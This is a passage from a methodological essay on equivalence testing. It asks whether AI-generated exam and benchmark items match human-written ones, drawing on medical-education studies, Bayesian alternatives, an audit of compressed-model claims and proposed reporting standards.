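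Once a margin is public, readers can work out the verdict from the interval, so the two p-values need not be reported. Without a margin, an author can call the pools "comparable" whatever the interval is. A sensible rule would therefore always require the interval, but require a margin and verdict only from authors who say that the pools match.

### Screening items one at a time

Exam boards can test each item on real candidates and drop the bad ones, whoever wrote them. If they do, the average of the pool may not matter. The workflow in *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, the Singapore study, ends with a decision to accept, revise, set aside or retire each item. Screening can help considerably. Removing one ethics question raised the reliability of the 30 AI-assisted questions from 0.38 to 0.45.

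But screening makes an item's source irrelevant only if the screening is accurate. In Singapore, discrimination (the correlation between an item and the rest of the test) averaged 0.09 for the AI-assisted items and 0.18 for the educators' items, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both sets. With only 73 doctors, each item's value has a standard error of about 0.12, so more than half of the variance between items is noise.

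Suppose one item from each source reaches 0.30, the study's threshold for good discrimination. Chance has probably raised both results, and the best estimate of an item's true discrimination lies between its own result and the average for its source. On these figures, the estimates are about 0.17 for the AI-assisted item and 0.23 for the educators' item. With 1,000 test-takers, they would be 0.28 and 0.29, and the source would hardly matter. Large testing programmes can therefore rely on screening much more than a single medical school can.

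Screening items one at a time also misses faults in the pool as a whole. ChatGPT's questions in Hong Kong, for example, mostly tested remembering and understanding facts. Even if each one passed, the exam would still test too little clinical reasoning.

A school can also compensate for weaker items by using more of them. The Singapore researchers estimate that a test would need 116 AI-assisted questions or 48 educator-written ones to reach a reliability of 0.70. The longer test may be a good choice if the AI-assisted questions are cheap enough and candidates have the time. The school would not need to claim that the two kinds of question match.

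### Validity and the use of scores

A more fundamental objection is that authorship has nothing to do with validity. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations, treat validity as how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of test scores. The measurement theorist Michael Kane describes validation as an argument in which the developer justifies the scoring, the generalization from these items to similar ones, the extrapolation from the test to performance outside it, and finally the decision based on the score. Kane's steps don't include establishing who wrote the items.

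The objection is right that a match is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. But a developer who claims a match usually wants to reuse the evidence for an existing test. The match is then a premise of their validity argument, and an equivalence test checks that premise. The *Standards* similarly call for a rationale and evidence behind any claim that people can use scores from alternate forms interchangeably.

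Kane's approach also helps investigators choose what to test. In Singapore, the researchers noticed that higher scorers seemed to lose more marks than others on the AI-assisted set, and the published reliabilities and standard deviations fit that pattern. If both sets measure the same ability, a doctor one standard deviation above average would lose about 2.9 marks and a doctor one standard deviation below average would lose about 1.1, though these estimates are rough because the reliabilities are imprecise. The same items would therefore shift scores more for a programme that selects the best trainees than for a board that only fails the weakest. An equivalence test on the average would hide that difference, so the investigator should test the gap between the sets at the scores where the decision is made.

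### Bayesian alternatives on one dataset

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true differences, and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. According to *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019), these methods are attractive partly because they treat the two hypotheses more equally than a frequentist test does.

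John Kruschke's version uses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), the range between the margins. The analyst finds the 95% highest density interval, the range of most probable differences that holds 95% of the posterior probability. The analyst concludes that the pools match if this interval lies wholly inside the region, concludes that they differ if it lies wholly outside, and otherwise withholds judgement.

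A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. Here, one hypothesis is that the true difference is inside the margins, and the other is that it is outside them. The Bayes factor equals the odds of a match after seeing the data divided by the odds before, and analysts often treat a value above 3 or 10 as sufficient evidence.

The table applies each method to a small example, the Singapore items, with an illustrative margin of 0.05. Average difficulty was 0.64 for the 30 AI-assisted items (standard deviation 0.26) and 0.70 for the 30 educator-written ones (standard deviation 0.22). The unrounded difference is −0.066, with a standard error of 0.062. The ROPE calculation uses a flat prior, and the Bayes factor uses a common default prior.

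| Method | Result | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | p = 0.29 | No significant difference |
| 90% interval alone | −0.17 to 0.04 | None |
| Two one-sided tests | p = 0.60 | Fail |
| ROPE | 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.06 | Undecided |
| Bayes factor | 3.5 in favour of a match | Match at a threshold of 3, undecided at 10 |

The Bayes factor seems to favour a match even though the observed difference is outside the margin. This is because the prior gives a 50% chance to a difference of more than 17 percentage points and only an 18% chance to a match. The data make such large differences unlikely, which raises the chance of a match to 44%, but under this prior it is still more likely than not that the pools don't match.

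The result also depends heavily on the width of the prior. Halving the width lowers the Bayes factor to 2.3, and doubling it raises the Bayes factor to 6.2. An analyst could therefore make a match look better supported by starting with a less plausible prior. The ROPE calculation with a flat prior is easier to interpret. It gives a 37% chance that the difference is within five points, a 60% chance that the AI-assisted items are more than five points harder, and a 3% chance that they are more than five points easier.

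Psychologists have argued over which method is best. In simulations for *Decisions about equivalence*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023) found that the Bayes factor detected equivalence more often than the other two methods, especially in small samples, and they recommended it. But it also wrongly indicated equivalence more often. With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations and the default prior, its false-positive rate exceeded 60% at both thresholds.

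Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulations after adjusting each method to have the same maximum false-positive rate. They ran 25,000 simulated datasets for each of 1,836 combinations of true difference, sample size, margin and prior. The Bayes factor and ROPE then performed almost identically to a frequentist test, and the width of the prior no longer mattered. To keep false positives at 5%, the Bayes factor threshold had to range from 4.0 to 196.2 depending on the design, so no single conventional threshold works for all designs. The usual ROPE procedure is instead too conservative, with a false-positive rate well below 5%.

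Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024) reply in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that these results have little bearing on how researchers use the methods in practice. That is a fair description, since few people calibrate a threshold for their own design, but it is also a reason not to let developers support a match with an off-the-shelf Bayes factor. Göppert, Meyen and Franz give another reason in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*. When they allowed each method to return "undecided", the Bayes factor was biased towards equivalence, and they could not remove the bias by changing its thresholds symmetrically. They suggest that interval-based rules may be better suited to choosing between equivalence, difference and indecision.

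Campbell and Gustafson also give the Bayes factor threshold that minimizes the average loss for someone who believes the prior. The threshold is k(1 − q)/q, where q is the prior probability of a match and k is how many times worse a false claim of a match is than a missed one. With the example's prior probability of 18%, the threshold is 4.5 if both errors are equally bad and 45 if a false match is ten times worse. The observed Bayes factor of 3.5 is below both thresholds. This is a good way to use a Bayes factor when an exam board can defend its prior, for instance with earlier comparisons of the same model and blueprint.

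For very small samples, Campbell and Gustafson recommend a more powerful frequentist test in place of the two one-sided tests, but it would not make up for the Singapore comparison having only 30 items from each source. On the Singapore figures, the two one-sided tests could not show equivalence even with a margin of 0.10, whatever the observed averages. The alternative would show equivalence if the observed difference were below about 0.014, but this would happen only about 18% of the time even if there were no true difference.

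### An audit of claims about compressed models

Developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run, for instance by storing their weights with fewer bits, and often say the compressed model is as good as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 17 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software vendors' documents. He excluded one because its recorded quotation did not appear in the source, which left 16.

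None of the 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave the measured result rather than a tolerance. None released item-by-item results for the tasks its claim was about, although three did for other tasks. Five reported too little for Singh to assess whether their evaluations were large enough. The sample is small and he does not present it as representative, but it suggests that developers do not adopt equivalence testing without outside pressure.

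Singh proposes a reporting standard with five requirements:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn, the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is right, next to the difference in average score.
4. State the number of items used and the number required.
5. Release the item-by-item results.

Churn matters because opposite changes cancel out in an average. In Singh's most extreme experimental case, the scores of two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other was wrong.

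The required numbers of items in the standard are too low. Singh calculates them as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √c / m)²,

where c is the churn and m is the margin. He describes this as giving 80% power when the true difference is zero, and an appendix repeats that assumption. But as the earlier derivation showed, an equivalence test with no true difference needs 1.282 in place of 0.842, because it can fail on either side. Singh's numbers give about 60% power. The correct ones are 39% larger, so the typical requirement for MMLU at a two-point margin rises from 2,164 items to about 3,000. The same slip explains his statement that detecting a difference takes more items than showing equivalence at the same margin. With the right value, showing equivalence takes about 9% more.

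The correction hardly affects the audit's results. Singh found that ten of the 11 assessable evaluations had enough items for a two-point margin. His published figures imply that each of the ten still has more than four times the corrected requirement at his central estimate of churn. The eleventh, from the paper on the compression method GPTQ, used 1,838 items, fewer than Singh's requirement of 2,010 and the corrected one of about 2,780. Most of these evaluations were therefore large enough to support a claim of equivalence at that margin, but nobody had stated a margin or run the test.

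The audit also shows how much a verdict depends on the margin. When Singh temporarily used each source's largest reported difference as its margin, the number of claims with too few items rose from one to five. It fell to four after he excluded a claim, and returned to one when he went back to the two-point margin he had registered. He documents these changes, which he would not have made if the sources had declared their own margins.

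Declaring a margin and releasing item-level results also apply directly to item pools. The developer of a private benchmark can publish a table showing which models answered each numbered item correctly without publishing the questions. The scoring rules also have to be identical. When Singh changed only the program that extracts the final answer from a model's response, the reported accuracy on one benchmark rose from 23% to 57%. If AI-written and human-written items expect answers in different formats, the extraction program could create a difference or hide one.

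The paired test and its sample sizes do not carry over, because AI-written and human-written pools contain different items. Singh compares two models on the same items, so difficult items lower both scores and most of that variation cancels out. To show that one model's scores on the two pools match within two points, a developer would need about 10,700 items from each source if the model gets half of them right. To show the same for the average score of a large group of test-takers, the developer would need about 1,700 items from each source if item difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.20.

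Churn has no exact equivalent either, because no item appears in both pools. The closest substitute is to report how much the gap varies between topics and between test-takers. In the AHEAD trial, for example, the overall gap was small, but two topics had much larger gaps in opposite directions.

Repeated generation matters for a similar reason. Singh compared two compression methods on eight combinations of model and benchmark, using five random samples of the calibration text that the methods need. In five of the eight combinations, changing the sample changed which method performed better. This result does not measure how much item pools vary between generation runs, but it is a good reason to test more than one run.

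### Matching the wording to the evidence

Much of the disagreement over a rule would disappear if authors chose words that fit their evidence. A conclusion should not use "comparable" on its own, because the word doesn't specify which property is being compared or within what margin.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "No difference detected" | The interval for the difference next to the phrase, and no conclusion that the pools match |
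| "Rated as highly" | A margin in rating points, and raters who have shown that they catch planted flaws |
| "Comparable in difficulty" | An equivalence test on average difficulty, with a margin fixed in advance and an interval that allows for the sampling of items |
| "As good as expert items" | Non-inferiority tests on wrong keys and discrimination, against items by several experts that meet a minimum standard |
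| "Ranks models the same way" | Agreement with a human-written set that is not worse, by more than a set margin, than the agreement between two human-written sets |
| "Interchangeable" | The same blueprint, equivalent averages and spreads, no more wrong keys, and individual scores that agree about as well as on two human-written forms |

In Singapore, the doctors' ratings of clarity differed by 0.03 on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.03. These ratings would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 points. They could support the claim "rated as equally clear" if the doctors had shown that they notice unclear questions. The AI-written items had only half the discrimination of the educators' items, so the ratings could not support any claim further down the table.

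A reviewer can check most claims with six questions:

1. Which model, prompt and editing process produced the items, and how many did the developer discard?
2. Who wrote the human items, and why are they the right comparison?
3. Which property has to match, by what margin, and who chose the margin and when?
4. What is the interval for the difference, and does it allow for the sampling of items as well as test-takers?
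5. How many prompts, pools and properties did the developer try before reporting this one?
6. Where are the item-level results?

Equivalence testing should matter more when a mistake would do more harm. Low-stakes practice questions seldom need a claim of equivalence. Suppose a lecturer uses a model to write revision questions. Little harm follows if they turn out five points easier than last year's, but students may learn the wrong answer from a faulty key. The lecturer should therefore have somebody check the answer keys, watch for questions that strong students get wrong, and let students report problems. The lecturer can then just say that a model wrote the questions and a colleague checked them, which is more informative than "comparable" and requires no statistics.

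A company that chooses a model based on a benchmark has more to lose. The earlier example had two models three points apart and allowed their gap to change by up to 1.5 points. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the items, showing equivalence within that margin requires about 15,000 items from each source. Few developers will collect that many. The company would do better to test both models on a sample of its own tasks. The benchmark's developer should report the interval without claiming that the generated items preserve close rankings.

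Safety benchmarks need the most care, partly because the rates that matter can be very low. Suppose a laboratory releases a model only if it behaves dangerously on no more than 2% of test items. If AI-written items provoke the behaviour half as often as human-written ones, a model with a true rate of 4% on the human-written items will appear to meet the limit. A five-point margin would allow this two-point gap. The laboratory needs a non-inferiority test showing that the rate of dangerous behaviour on AI-written items is no more than, say, one percentage point below the rate on human-written items. With rates near 2% and one response per item, that takes about 2,400 items from each source. Someone outside the laboratory should set the margin, and outside evaluators should have access to the item-level results even if the items stay secret. Until the AI-written items pass such a test, the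 laboratory should keep human-written items in the evaluation and report the two results separately.
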